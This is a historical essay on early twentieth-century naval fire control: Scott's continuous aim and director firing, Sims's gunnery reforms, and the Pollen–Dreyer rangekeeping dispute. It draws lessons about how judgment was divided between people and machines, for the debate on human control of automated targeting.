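# Lessons from naval fire control for keeping humans meaningful in automated targeting

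## How naval guns were aimed and who decided what

Naval fire control is the work of measuring where a target is, predicting where it will be, aiming and firing the gun, and correcting after a miss. Around 1900 the men at each gun did most of this by eye and hand. By 1945 central sights, gyroscopes and mechanical computers did much of it, and on some ships motors swung the guns into position with no crewman at the handwheel. Throughout this change, officers, inventors and manufacturers argued about which judgments people should keep. Armed forces now face that question again with software that proposes targets, where the machine also helps choose what to shoot at.

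The question arose at sea because fighting ranges grew. Mindell's history of control engineering, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), puts the usual range at the turn of the century at 2,000 to 4,000 yards. At Jutland in 1916, the largest naval battle of the First World War, the British and German fleets fought at 14,000 to 18,000 yards. Guns and powder had improved, and ships had become faster, before anyone had a reliable way to aim at such distances from a rolling, pitching deck.

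### Short range: one man at the gun

At a few hundred yards, one man could do nearly everything needed to aim a gun. William Sims, an American naval officer who championed gunnery training, affectionately describes an old-fashioned gun captain of this kind in *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing* (1904). The gun captain did not want advice. He judged distance by what he could make out on the enemy's deck. At 800 yards he could tell an officer from a sailor, at 600 he could see a good pair of side whiskers, and at 400 he could hear the men swearing. He allowed for the distance by aiming at a higher or lower point, often the topsail yard.

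The ship's rolling made the gunner's work harder. Mindell describes the usual method as setting the sight relative to the deck, waiting for the roll to bring the target into view, and firing a little early to allow for reaction time. That allowance varied a good deal from shot to shot and from man to man, and it caused many of the misses. In 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy fitted a more sensitive handwheel and a better telescope, so that a gunner could hold his sight on the target all through the roll. The US Navy adopted the method in 1902. It improved shooting greatly and narrowed the gap between gifted and ordinary gunners, but it did not help them find the range to the enemy.

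### Long range: one shot, task by task

Beyond a few thousand yards, aiming a naval gun involves several tasks that no single person can do from beside the gun. Following one shot is the easiest way to see them.

Somebody must first find a ship, identify it as an enemy and choose it over the others in view. *Fire Control* (1904), an article written for American naval officers, leaves the ship's captain to choose the target, the type of shell and the moment to open fire. The captain may delegate the active work, but "he alone is responsible". The article has long passages on communications, watching the shells fall and finding the range, but none on finding or identifying the enemy. Sims too begins with a target the commanding officer has already named. Both writers were picturing ships fighting in plain sight of each other, which is probably why neither thought these tasks needed a method.

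The next step is to find the target's range and bearing, meaning its distance and direction. The range can be slightly wrong and still produce a hit, because a shell falls at a slope, and one that would have landed just behind the ship strikes its side on the way down. Gunners called this margin the danger space. For a six-inch gun and a target thirty feet high, *Fire Control* gives it as 414 yards at a range of 2,000 yards, 90 yards at 5,000 and 45 yards at 7,000. But makers of one-man rangefinders claimed an accuracy of little better than ten per cent, which is 500 yards at 5,000. Sims gave a smaller error, but it was still more than 100 yards at 6,000 for the best instruments. *Estimating Distances* (1904) reports a general view that at target practice the best rangefinder was the gun itself. Gunners fired a trial shot, saw where it fell, and lengthened or shortened the range until the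 shots bracketed the target.

A correct range does not stay correct. A ship steaming at ten knots directly towards or away from its target changes the distance by about six yards a second, so at 5,000 yards a good setting on that six-inch gun went stale in fifteen seconds. The speed at which the distance changes is the range rate, in yards per minute. The US Navy's later textbook, Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Surface Fire Control Problem*, computes it by splitting each ship's motion into two parts, one along the line of sight and one across it. Adding the parts along the line gives the range rate:

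dR = Yo + Yt

Here Yo is the firing ship's speed along the line and Yt is the target's, each negative if it shortens the distance. Two ships steaming straight at each other, each at 30 knots, close at 60 knots, or about 2,000 yards a minute.

That case is easy because the rate holds steady. Usually the rate changes, even when neither ship turns. Mindell reproduces an example from a 1915 proposal for a computing machine, in which two ships at 30 knots pass on opposite, parallel courses 10,000 yards apart. By geometry, the range falls by about 1,700 yards a minute when the ships are 18,000 yards apart, and by about 1,400 at 14,000 yards. As they pass, the range stops changing for an instant and then begins to grow. An officer who measured the rate once and relied on it for five minutes would get the range badly wrong.

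Motion across the line of sight requires deflection, the sideways allowance that makes a shell meet a moving target. At the longest ranges, a shell could spend a minute in the air. In that time a ship at 25 knots covers about 840 yards, roughly four times the length of a battleship of the day, and if it is crossing the line of fire, the gun must point that far ahead of it. Sims put the flight of a twelve-inch shell over six miles at 19 seconds, during which the same target would still move about 270 yards.

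Wind pushes the shell, and the shell's spin makes it drift to the right. When the deck tilts sideways to the line of fire, the raised barrel swings towards the low side and dips slightly, so the shell goes wide and usually a little short. Someone has to allow for all this before anyone aims and fires, and by 1904 officers were proposing to regulate even the moment of firing. *Fire Control* suggested a clockwork timekeeper that would ring a bell at every gun. While the bell rang, the man aiming would know his sight was set correctly and could fire. When it stopped, another man, the sight setter, would change the setting.

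An observer high on the mast did the spotting, which meant watching where the shells fell and ordering corrections. If they all splashed 300 yards short, he called for 300 yards more. In practice the fall of the shells was much harder to judge, because the target hid any that fell beyond it, and a hit could look much like one of those misses. Judging distance by how high a splash appeared against the target could also mislead him. To an observer 100 feet up, looking at a target ten feet high and 6,000 yards off, a splash that seemed level with the target's top was 666 yards too far. *Fire Control* held that anyone could learn to see a splash, but that only experience taught an officer what to conclude from it.

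### Taking judgment away from the gun

Sims saw that, because of these difficulties, a navy had to choose how to train its gunners before it chose its machines. It could train the man at the gun as a marksman, who estimates the range, directs the setting of the sight, aims, fires and studies the result, as a hunter does. Or it could train him as a gun pointer, "whose sole duty is to aim as ordered". Sims admitted that marksmen would be far better if available, since the captain would then need only to name the target and give permission to fire. The choice depended on whether the human eye could judge long distances.

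Sims cited a trial in which about thirty observers on two vessels estimated the distance to a target ship. A third were experienced officers and most of the rest were gun pointers. At 1,193 yards, with the target side-on, most estimates were close enough to hit, although the highest and lowest differed by 1,200 yards. When the target turned end-on at the same distance, the spread doubled and fewer than half as many observers on the larger vessel came close enough. Beyond 2,100 yards, never more than one observer on each vessel came close enough, and it was not consistently the same one. Sims added that when several guns were firing, a pointer could seldom pick out his own splash through the smoke. He concluded that range officers, posted where they could see, should judge the distance and that the pointer should aim.

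The conclusion looks sound for big guns at long range, and Sims did not apply it more widely. He thought riflemen on land should remain marksmen because they often had to act alone. In Britain, Percy Scott recommended the paper to officers concerned with gunnery training and introduced extracts from it in *Gunnery Lecture No. III* (1904).

Sims also ranked the causes of missing and put aiming errors last. He assumed for illustration that an expert pointer could keep his shots within a band four feet high at 1,600 yards and fifteen feet high at 6,000. Errors in the range and the uneven power of the charges did far more harm. He applied this to a magazine story in which battleships fought at six miles, and reckoned that even with perfect aim a twelve-inch gun would hit once in 48 shots, when it carried no more than 60. By the method he used elsewhere in the paper, the figure should be about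 one in 24. If some appliance could hold the sight on the target automatically, he wrote, the navy "could dispense with human ones", meaning pointers, but it would still score few hits at long range.

So the pointer had little left to judge, at least on paper, well before anyone built a machine to replace him. Officers were to make those judgments instead, and the machines that followed were mostly added to work that people had already divided among themselves. *Fire Control* described the whole ship as a machine, with the captain as its operator and the crew as its working parts. The machine had to be a "thinking" one, and its parts were to be interchangeable. If shellfire cut the communications, the officers in charge of each group of guns were to control their own fire.

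The textbook later divided the official problem into five steps: establish the target's present position, compute how far the gun must point away from the line of sight, correct for the tilt of the deck, compute the orders to the guns, and correct the fall of shot. These steps start with a target already given and don't cover finding, identifying or choosing one. The textbook also reminded students that the machines "can not think" and that their answers could be no better than the information a person put into them.

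### Terms for the human part

In current debates about automation, meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough information, time and authority over a weapon for its use to be their decision. A captain who can see the ship he chooses as a target, and can order his guns to stop, has a good deal of this control. He would have much less if he had a few seconds to approve a target he knew only from a reading on a dial.

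Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that exercised it. It could weaken the fallback in *Fire Control*, in which an officer controls his own guns when communications fail, because an officer who never does this in practice may do it poorly.

Trust calibration means matching reliance on a machine to how reliable it is in the current situation. A rangefinder that can be trusted at 2,000 yards may deserve very little trust at 6,000. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A gunnery officer would show this bias if he kept using a computed range while salvo after salvo fell short.

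### Weak links and strong links

The arguments about particular machines reflected two views of the operator, which Mindell calls the weak link and the strong link. If the operator is a weak link, he is unreliable and the engineer should replace him where possible. The strong-link view holds that he can do things the machine cannot, such as smoothing out noisy data or recognising a pattern, so the engineer should give him better information and better means of passing it on. Mindell's example of a strong link is the American officer before the First World War who plotted successive ranges on a chart, averaged them by eye, threw out the wild readings and watched the trend.

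Which view people took depended on more than evidence about human ability. Mindell observes, in writing about the Sperry Gyroscope Company, an American maker of gyroscopes and gun-control equipment, that it depended partly on whether the machine would automate an officer's job or an enlisted man's. It also depended on how many men were available, how fast a service could train them, and what the mechanisms of the day could do. Salesmanship mattered too, since the same automatic gunsight could be sold as a way to extend a veteran's powers or to make a novice shoot like a veteran. Claims about what operators can and cannot do therefore need checking against trials, especially when they come from someone with a machine to sell or a position to protect.

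Sims's paper is a fair test of the point because Sims, an officer, proposes moving judgment from enlisted men to officers. His evidence is stronger than his rank might suggest, since about ten of the thirty observers were experienced officers, and beyond 2,100 yards nearly all of them must have failed along with the pointers. A range officer was suited to the work because he was stationed above the smoke and had practiced spotting, not because he was an officer. Rank may still explain why hardly anyone thought of training enlisted men for the post.

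In 1904, Sims and *Fire Control* favoured a scheme that divided the ten tasks in the chain among people differently from the older practice. Around 1900, navies were somewhere between the two.

| Task | Older practice | 1904 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the target | Captain and officers, by eye | No change |
| 2. Identify it | Captain and officers, by eye | No change |
| 3. Choose it | Captain | Captain |
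| 4. Measure range and bearing | Gun captain, by eye | Observer and gunnery officer, with trial shots and instruments |
| 5. Predict its movement | Gun captain, by judgment | Gunnery officer, from the observer's reports |
| 6. Correct for wind and roll | Gun captain | Gunnery officer for wind, pointer for roll |
| 7. Aim | Gun captain | Pointer |
| 8. Fire | Gun captain, once the captain allows it | Pointer, once the captain allows it and while the bell rings |
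| 9. Spot | Gun captain | Observer on the mast |
| 10. Correct | Gun captain | Gunnery officer, through the sight setters |

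## The case for one officer aiming all the guns

By 1904 reformers wanted officers to judge the range and watch the splashes, leaving gunners to aim and fire. In 1898 Percy Scott had given gunners the means to do this much better, and from 1905 he tried to persuade the Royal Navy to move most of this work to a single sight high above the deck.

### Continuous aim

Scott got the idea for his first reform from one of his gunners. According to the historian Morison (1950), Scott's crews in the cruiser *Scylla* were shooting badly on a rough day when he noticed one man doing better than the rest. The man was turning his elevating wheel back and forth, apparently without knowing it, which offset part of the ship's roll. Scott thought that with the right equipment every gunner could learn to do this on purpose.

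Existing elevating gear was slow because gunners used it only to set the barrel at a fixed angle for the range. Scott changed the gear ratio so that gunners could raise and lower the barrel as fast as the ship rolled. Earlier telescopes sat on the barrel and kicked back into the gunner's eye, so most men ignored them. Scott's new mounting kept the telescope still while the barrel recoiled through a sleeve. For daily practice, he hung a small target at the muzzle. A crank moved it up and down while the gunner followed it and shot at it with a small rifle inside the big gun.

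If a ship rolls five degrees in ten seconds, her guns swing half a degree each second, which at 1,600 yards moves the point of aim up or down by about 42 feet per second. Under the old method, a gunner who pressed the button a tenth of a second late threw his shot about four feet high or low. With continuous aim, his sight was still on the target, so the same delay had little effect on his shot.

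Navies were ready to listen to the case for one officer aiming all the guns. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Who are those thin men, papa, with old clothes on?* (1909) names the *Scylla*'s record shooting and the battle of Santiago in the Spanish-American War, where neither side shot well, as two events of 1898 that drew attention to gunnery. Morison counts 121 hits from 9,500 shots in that war, about one in 80, all at fairly close range.

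William Sims learned the method from Scott on the China Station in 1900, altered the gear on his own ship and sent Washington 13 reports about it over two years. At first nobody answered. Then the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's guns, replied that American equipment was as good as British, that training was up to ships' officers, and that continuous aim was impossible. In its experiments on dry land, five men at the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not keep up with a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But at sea a heavy barrel tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the crew needs much less force to keep it on target. Scott's ships and some American ones were already using continuous aim. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 as Inspector of Target Practice. By 1905, according to the University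 of Houston, continuous aim was standard in the US Navy.

How much it improved the shooting is harder to establish. Morison gives a gain in accuracy of about 3,000 per cent in six years, but he asks readers to take his word for it and admits that the figure does not mean much. As a comparison, he says that in 1899 five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later one gunner hit a target of 75 by 25 feet fifteen times in a minute at the same range. This compares a poor result from five ships with what was probably one gunner's best, and training had changed along with the gear. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2017) gives a sixfold improvement for the *Scylla* alone, which is easier to believe.

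The American results also come from a short range, where finding the distance was the easy part. Fullam and Hart, in an American ordnance textbook, called holding the sight on the target the greatest source of error, whereas Sims had ranked aiming errors last. Both could be right, because Fullam and Hart assumed the sight was already set for about the correct range, while Sims was writing about expert pointers at distances where setting the range was the main difficulty.

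Morison argues that before continuous aim the gun pointer was an "individual artist" who estimated the range, allowed for his own reaction time and fired while his sight was still off the target. Afterwards, in his account, pointers were "trained technicians" who all shot about equally well. Morison is persuasive that timing stopped being a personal gift, but "technician" undersells the rest of the job. Scott (1919), in *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy*, compares working the wheel while looking through the telescope to steering a bicycle, and says that it took much practice. The pointer still saw the target and fired the gun himself. He was a strong part of the system because the equipment built on something a good gunner already did.

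Officers gained the most status. Morison writes that after 1903 the gunnery officer became one of the most powerful people on board, and promotions soon reflected this.

### How director firing worked

Scott's second reform was to aim and fire all the big guns from one place. He did not claim the idea was new. In his first ship, a sailing frigate, crews heaved each gun round until it lined up with a cord stretched over a mark on the deck, set its elevation with a wooden batten and fired together on a word of command. In 1885 Lieutenant R. H. Peirse designed a good central sight, but the navy gave it up because it had no reliable way to send the sight's settings to the guns.

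*Fire Control* described the same weakness in 1904. Telephones and voice tubes were often out of order, the shock of firing was likely to disrupt them at the worst moment, and the sender could not be sure that the guns had understood. The article preferred a dial that showed the order at the gun. Electrical transmission had improved a good deal by 1905, when Scott offered a director that depended on it to the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy.

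The control officer, who sat aloft with the spotters, began a salvo (a group of shots fired together) by sending the range and deflection to the director, a telescopic sight on the mast with its own small crew. One man set these figures on the sight, which offset the telescope from the angle the guns would need. The director layer then turned a handwheel to keep his telescope on the target as the ship rolled, while a trainer did the same for direction. Electric cables carried their settings to every turret.

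In the turret, the gunlayer (the British name for a pointer) watched a dial with two pointers. One moved with the director and the other with his own gun, and he turned his wheel to keep them in line. A second man did the same for the gun's direction. This method was called follow-the-pointer, and on some later guns motors took over the work. Each turret also needed a small correction for its place in the ship, because parallel guns a hundred yards apart drop their shells a hundred yards apart.

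Once the guns were loaded and the captain had given permission, the director layer waited until his sight was on the target, then pressed one key to fire the whole salvo together. The spotters watched it land, and the control officer ordered a correction for the next.

### Why one sight might beat ten

The best argument for the director was that it made spotting possible. Naval Gazing explains that letting each turret aim for itself worked well enough when most ships had two turrets. After 1906 the new battleships had four or five, and if each fired when it was ready, an observer had almost no chance of telling the splashes apart. British trials in the Mediterranean, described in Weapons and Warfare, found that about four shells had to land together to bracket the target. Against a moving ship the salvoes also had to follow each other quickly, which took at least eight guns, presumably so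 that four could fire while the others reloaded.

The director layer also had a better view. Scott says that when the new battleships steamed at high speed, spray washed over the gun sights and the men behind them could not see the enemy. In some winds, smoke from the forward guns blinded the men at the guns behind. By his account, the Admiralty arranged its gunnery practices to avoid both problems, and for five years it trained its gunners for fine weather.

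The Admiralty fitted the director to one battleship, the *Neptune*, and tried it in March 1911. The ship fired so fast that Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, worried that it would use up its ammunition in thirty minutes. Scott replied that the enemy might be sunk in thirty seconds. Admiral John Jellicoe, who watched the trial and later commanded the British fleet at Jutland, advised fitting the director to every ship. The admiral whose flagship was the *Neptune* opposed this, and McKenna's successor, Winston Churchill, arranged a direct comparison.

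The *Thunderer* and her sister ship, the *Orion*, each carried ten 13.5-inch guns, but only the *Thunderer* had the director. The Admiralty picked the *Orion*, which was reputed to be the best shooting ship in the navy. Official figures in Hansard (1912), the record of Parliament, support that reputation, giving her 24 hits from 35 rounds at 2,400 yards when her gunlayers aimed for themselves. Another entry in Hansard (1912) shows 310 hits from 847 rounds, or 37 per cent, in the fleet's tests of 12-inch gunlayers the year before, though perhaps not at the same range.

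On 13 November 1912, off Bantry Bay in Ireland, the *Thunderer* and the *Orion* fired for three minutes at separate towed targets 9,000 yards away. The ships and targets all moved at 12 knots. The Dominion's *Naval Gunnery* (1913), quoting *The Times*, says the Admiralty had asked for rough weather, with the ships rolling at least five degrees each way. According to Scott, the *Thunderer* scored six times as many hits as the *Orion*. *The Times* reported five times as many, and an earlier cable in the Dominion's *Naval Gunnery* (1912) reported three.

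None of these accounts gives the number of rounds and hits. The closest is the Evening Star's *Marvellous Shooting* (1913), which credits the *Thunderer* with 37 hits from 50 rounds off Berehaven, in the same bay and at about the same time. If this was the same shoot, the *Orion* made between six and twelve hits. The article also reports that the *Thunderer* made 41 hits from 50 rounds at 10,000 yards a week later. These are newspaper figures for firing at a target that did not shoot back, and some are given only "on good authority".

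A second trial off Portland, about three weeks after the first, had the opposite result. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Big Gun Firing* (1912), the *Orion* demolished a target at 10,000 yards, while the *Thunderer* missed with her first three broadsides and hit with her last two. Scott hints that the newspapers got this wrong but gives no score of his own.

The two results are compatible. The weather off Portland seems to have been better, and the director helped most when rolling and smoke spoiled the view from the turrets. The three wasted broadsides also look like the result of a wrong range, which the director could not correct because it aimed the guns for whatever range the control officer supplied. Two short shoots with two ships are too few to show how much the crews affected the results. Still, a navy that expected to fight in the North Sea had good reason to give more weight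 to the rough-weather result.

### Resistance

Scott blamed the Admiralty's delay on professional jealousy. Jellicoe, whom Scott quotes, gave a milder account, saying that a great many officers doubted the director was better than the existing system and that it was unpopular even in some ships that had it. They had some grounds for doubt, since an earlier director had failed and the result off Portland supported them. The equipment was also expensive, at half a million pounds or more for the fleet according to the *Dominion*. Several ships had their masts behind a funnel, where smoke and heat could make the top unbearable, and Scott himself reckoned that moving mast and funnel would cost £50,000 to £60,000 a ship. Morison found that the men who had opposed Sims also had mixed motives, including honest disbelief and attachment to equipment they had designed.

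Only eight battleships had the director when war began in August 1914. That November, German cruisers sank the *Good Hope* and the *Monmouth* in rough weather off Coronel, Chile, killing everyone on board. Scott blamed the lack of directors. He had rigged one in the *Good Hope* himself when he commanded her squadron, but the navy scrapped it soon after he left. He overstated his case, because the British ships were also older and more weakly armed than the German ones and stood out against the evening sky. But he had a fair point about the difficulty of aiming guns separately in such a sea. By the time of Jutland, in 1916, nearly all the big ships had directors for their main guns, although six had little experience with them. Jellicoe wrote that the battle won over the remaining doubters.

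### When one error affects every gun

If the director layer aims badly, every gun is badly aimed. Suppose an aimer is right one time in five, and a gun hits whenever its aimer is right. Ten guns will average two hits a salvo whether they have ten separate aimers or one, but they will miss completely about one time in ten with separate aimers and four times in five with a single aimer.

The difference was smaller than this, because by 1912 even guns that aimed separately took their range from one control officer, and the range was the most likely thing to be wrong. A shared miss is also easier to correct, because the spotter knows what to order when ten splashes fall close together but learns very little when they are scattered.

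That reply works only for errors that a spotter can recognise. If the director is aimed at the wrong ship, the shells will fall around that ship and the corrections will bring them closer to it. Before the change, someone in a turret might have noticed the mistake, but afterwards the men there were watching dials instead of the target.

A single hit on the mast, or on the cables below it, could also disable the director. As a fallback, navies kept telescopic sights in the turrets so that gunlayers could aim locally if the director failed. One later American system could take its elevation from any of five directors, two of them in turrets. Local fire brought back the problems of smoke, spray and scattered splashes, so a ship relying on it fought at a disadvantage. Local fire also required gunlayers who could still aim after months of matching pointers.

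### What each person could see, decide and refuse

*Naval Gunfire*, a 1925 newspaper article, states that under director firing the gunlayers never see their target. Director firing was a less drastic change for the people above them.

| Person | Could see | Could decide | Could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Often little but smoke; had reports from aloft | Which ship to fight, and when to open and cease fire | Yes, for the whole ship |
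| Control officer | Target and splashes | Range, deflection and corrections | Could hold back a salvo and question the target |
| Director layer | Target, through a telescope | The instant of firing | Yes, by not pressing the key |
| Gunlayer under the director | Two pointers on a dial | Nothing about the target | Only for his own gun, with no view of the target to go on |
| Gunlayer in local fire | Target, if smoke and spray allowed | Aim and the instant of firing | Yes, for his own gun |

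The director layer pressed the firing key, but only with the captain's permission, and who was responsible for the shot is a separate question. A captain could have the authority to permit fire without being able to see the target clearly himself. James Fergusson commanded the *Thunderer* at Jutland, and the Battle of Jutland Crew Lists Project's *Fergusson, James Andrew* reproduces his report. Because of smoke and haze, he could see nothing clearly from the bridge or from the conning tower, the armoured post from which he fought the ship. He "had to trust entirely to statements from aloft" when choosing a target.

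Fergusson would have seen no better through the haze without the director. But he was approving targets based on reports he could not check, and because one key fired all ten guns, a mistake by the men aloft would have misdirected all of them. He could still refuse to fire, and he did so later that night when a German battlecruiser flashed a challenge at the *Thunderer* and turned away, because he did not want to give away the fleet's position.

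## Pollen's case for taking operators out of the calculation, and the Royal Navy's reply

A director could not correct a wrong range, and in the decade before the First World War the Royal Navy argued over how the control officer should work out the range. Arthur Pollen, a civilian inventor, wanted a machine to do nearly all the calculation. Frederic Dreyer, a serving gunnery officer, designed one that left much of it to the men in the plotting room. The Admiralty chose Dreyer's, and historians still disagree about whether the navy lost ships at Jutland because of the choice.

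### The dumaresq and the Vickers clock

Early fire control relied mainly on two simple instruments. Lieutenant John Dumaresq invented the first, the dumaresq, around 1902, and by 1913 the navy had bought about a thousand of them. It was a small model of the two ships' motion. A bar across the top represented the firing ship's course, and a ring slid along it to show her speed. A second bar hung from the ring. The operator turned this bar to the enemy's estimated course and slid a pointer along it to the enemy's estimated speed, so that the tip of the pointer showed how the enemy was moving relative to his own ship. He then lined up a disc below the pointer with the target's bearing. From the disc's markings he read the range rate and the speed across the line of sight, which he needed for the deflection.

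These figures were correct only for the moment he took them. To keep a running range, the crew used a Vickers clock, a clockwork dial marked in yards. An operator set the pointer to the latest range and the clock's speed to the range rate. If the range was 8,000 yards and growing by 200 yards a minute, the pointer reached 8,200 after one minute and 8,400 after two. Percy Scott worked with Vickers on the design, and the navy ordered 246 clocks in 1906.

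Neither instrument could measure the enemy's course or speed, so officers estimated them and then compared the clock with fresh rangefinder readings. If the clock showed 8,400 yards and the rangefinder kept giving 8,600, their estimate was probably wrong, and they tried other values until the two agreed. They could also work the dumaresq backwards, using successive ranges and bearings to look for a course and speed that would account for them.

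### What a fixed rate does to the range

The clock ran at one speed until somebody changed it. The earlier example of two ships at 30 knots, passing on opposite, parallel courses 10,000 yards apart, shows how much this could matter. Along their tracks they close at 2,025 yards a minute. Suppose an officer starts the clock when the enemy is still 15,000 yards ahead, measured along the track. By Pythagoras's theorem the range is

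√(15,000² + 10,000²) = 18,028 yards

and the range rate along the line of sight is

2,025 × 15,000 ÷ 18,028 = 1,685 yards a minute

A well-set dumaresq would give this rate correctly. After two minutes the enemy is 10,949 yards ahead along the track, and the true range, by the same formula, is 14,829 yards. The clock has subtracted 1,685 yards for each minute and reads 14,657 yards.

| Minutes | True range (yards) | True rate of fall (yards a minute) | Clock reading (yards) | Error (yards, rounded) |
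|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,028 | 1,685 | 18,028 | 0 |
| 1 | 16,381 | 1,604 | 16,343 | 40 |
| 2 | 14,829 | 1,496 | 14,657 | 170 |
| 3 | 13,403 | 1,349 | 12,972 | 430 |
| 4 | 12,149 | 1,150 | 11,287 | 860 |

The clock reads too low, so the shells fall short. A spotter can order corrections, but the error grows by about 130 yards in the second minute, 260 in the third and 430 in the fourth, so a correction that was right for one salvo is too small for the next.

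Operators could reduce the error by resetting the rate. Doing this perfectly once a minute, and changing nothing else, would cut the clock's error after four minutes from 860 yards to about 250. Each reset needed a new reading from the dumaresq and a turn of a handle. A spinning disc drove a small rubber wheel pressed against it, and the operator changed the clock's speed by moving the wheel towards or away from the disc's centre. The wheel tended to slip as he dragged it, so operators avoided frequent changes. They changed the rate in quick jumps and put up with the error in between.

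### Pollen's machine

Naval Gazing's *Rangekeeping Part 2* (2019) describes Pollen as completely lacking in obvious qualifications for the job. He had trained as a lawyer and managed the Linotype company, which made newspaper equipment. In 1900 a cousin in the navy invited him to watch gunnery practice at Malta. The ships fired at no more than 1,500 yards, although guns of the same type were firing on land in South Africa at 8,000 yards or more. Officers told him they lacked an adequate rangefinder. Pollen had his company's engineers work out how the range changes between two ships on opposite courses, and concluded from their answer that a better rangefinder would not be enough.

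He and his designer, Harold Isherwood, eventually built the Argo Clock, which kept recalculating the range rate as it ran. Epstein (2025), in *Analog Superpowers*, presents the connection between range rate and bearing rate as the heart of the invention. It follows from the geometry. Let V be the speed of one ship relative to the other, R the range, and θ the angle between the line of sight and the direction of that relative motion. Then

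dR/dt = −V cos θ

dθ/dt = V sin θ ÷ R

In the example, θ starts at about 34 degrees, with the line of sight turning at 3.6 degrees a minute. As θ grows, its cosine shrinks and the range falls more slowly. The falling range also makes the line of sight turn faster. Nobody can calculate either quantity for long without the other, but the Vickers clock dealt only with range.

The Argo Clock dealt with both by using mechanical integrators. In a simple integrator, a disc turns at a steady speed and drives a smaller part resting on its surface, which turns slowly near the disc's centre and quickly near its rim. If the smaller part's distance from the centre represents the range rate, its total rotation represents the change in range. The wheel and disc in the Vickers clock worked this way but slipped when the rate changed. Isherwood's integrator could change its rate while running, and another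 part of the machine adjusted that rate as the range and bearing changed. Once operators had entered the starting range and bearing and both ships' courses and speeds, the clock could follow the second column of the table without anyone adjusting the rate.

Pollen argued for the machine partly because, as Naval Gazing sums up his view, the way forward was to eliminate human error. With the older instruments, operators had to set the dumaresq, read the rate, set the clock, notice when the rate was out of date and start again. They also had to read the clock and pass the range on, because the clock's mechanism was too weak to drive an electrical transmitter. At each step they could misread a dial or turn a handle too far, and in battle they would be working under fire. The weak-link argument is most convincing here, because most of the steps were copying or arithmetic and removing the operator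 from them lost very little judgment.

Pollen still wanted human spotters. He thought only spotting could find the range at which to set the guns, since wind and other influences on the shell made it differ from the measured distance. His machine was meant to cancel out the movement of the two ships, so that spotters could correct the fire as though both were standing still.

The machine also kept generating ranges when smoke hid the enemy, and these stayed correct as long as the enemy did not turn. It suited captains who wanted to manoeuvre, too. According to *The Long range Battle and Shell debate*, Captain Frederick Ogilvy asked Pollen for a "helm-free" system, one that would keep working while the firing ship turned. Ogilvy feared what torpedoes could do to a long, rigid line of battleships. He had set the fleet's gunnery record, and Pollen lost a valuable ally when Ogilvy died in 1909.

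The weak point was the input data. In the example, if an officer estimated the enemy's speed at 27 knots instead of 30, even a perfect Argo Clock would be about 235 yards off after four minutes. A plain Vickers clock would do about as well if its operators knew the right speed and reset the rate every minute.

Pollen's first plan for finding the enemy's course and speed was to plot each range and bearing on a chart, allow for his own ship's movement and draw the enemy's track. This required very accurate bearings. An error of one degree misplaces a ship 15,000 yards away by about 260 yards, and the compasses of 1900 could not follow the side-to-side swing of a ship's bow closely enough. Pollen therefore also worked on gyroscopes, and produced a stabilised mount that held a rangefinder on the target. *The Long range Battle and Shell debate* credits the mount with letting operators take ranges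 five times as fast. The navy bought the mount in large numbers, including for ships that never carried his clock.

### Dreyer's table

Dreyer designed for the battle he thought likely. According to Naval Gazing, he accepted that the range rate could change very quickly but did not expect it to do so often in action. The geometry supports him if the two fleets steam in roughly the same direction. For two ships at 20 knots, 12,000 yards apart, on courses that differ by 20 degrees, a fixed-rate clock with the right starting rate would be off by less than 40 yards after four minutes, compared with 860 yards for the ships passing in opposite directions.

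The Dreyer Table began with a plot of range against time. If the range was falling steadily, the marks formed a sloping line whose steepness was the range rate. An operator judged the line by eye, as American officers did on their charts. Around 1910 Dreyer added a separate plot of bearing against time. Because the plots were separate, a bad bearing did not spoil the range plot, whereas on Pollen's chart it would have put the enemy in the wrong place.

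Dreyer combined these plots with a dumaresq and a range clock. Dreyer's table drew the clock's range on the same paper as the rangefinder readings, so when the clock began to drift, the operators saw the two lines separate and could correct it. Pollen's equipment also showed errors, but Naval Gazing judges Dreyer's display more effective. This mattered because people can correct a machine only if they notice that it is wrong.

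Dreyer's prototype plotted the rangefinder readings automatically, and so did some early service tables. Later tables went back to manual plotting by operators at keyboards, which let them combine readings from several rangefinders. A steady error in a single rangefinder is hard to detect because its readings agree with each other. With four on the same plot, an operator can see when one disagrees with the rest. If the errors are independent and of similar size, averaging four readings also halves the random error. The navy had brought people back to do something the automatic plotter could not, which is a good example of the strong-link view.

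Reading a plot by eye had its limits too. Suppose an operator receives perfect ranges for the first two minutes of the earlier example and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives a rate of 1,600 yards a minute, but by the end of the two minutes the true rate has fallen to 1,496. A practised operator would notice the marks starting to curve and allow for it, but with only a few scattered readings he might well see no curve.

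Dreyer's equipment also grew more automatic. The Mark III table used a gyrocompass to allow for the firing ship's turns, and the electrical dumaresq of the Mark IV could feed its range rate to the clock continuously, so nobody had to copy the figure across. By 1916 the newest Dreyer Tables did much of the work that Pollen had wanted to take from operators, though older ships still had fixed-rate clocks.

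### Why the Admiralty chose Dreyer

Cost counted heavily against Pollen. In 1907 budget cuts ended a plan to buy an early version of his clocks for half the fleet. *The Long range Battle and Shell debate* also gives cost as the reason the Admiralty later preferred Dreyer's system. According to Naval Gazing, Pollen also hurt his own case by advertising results that his equipment could deliver only after much more development, and by making enemies in the Admiralty. His first sea trials, in 1905 and 1906, showed promise but failed.

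Another obstacle for Pollen, according to Epstein, was the Admiralty's fear of "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. If the whole fleet relied on a machine that only his company could make, he could charge what he liked for repairs and improvements. The navy had also been paying him to keep his work exclusive. In 1912 it declined to renew this arrangement, leaving him free to sell abroad, and in 1913 it formally adopted the Dreyer Table. Pollen stopped seeking the Admiralty's support that year, according to the publisher's summary of *The Pollen Papers*.

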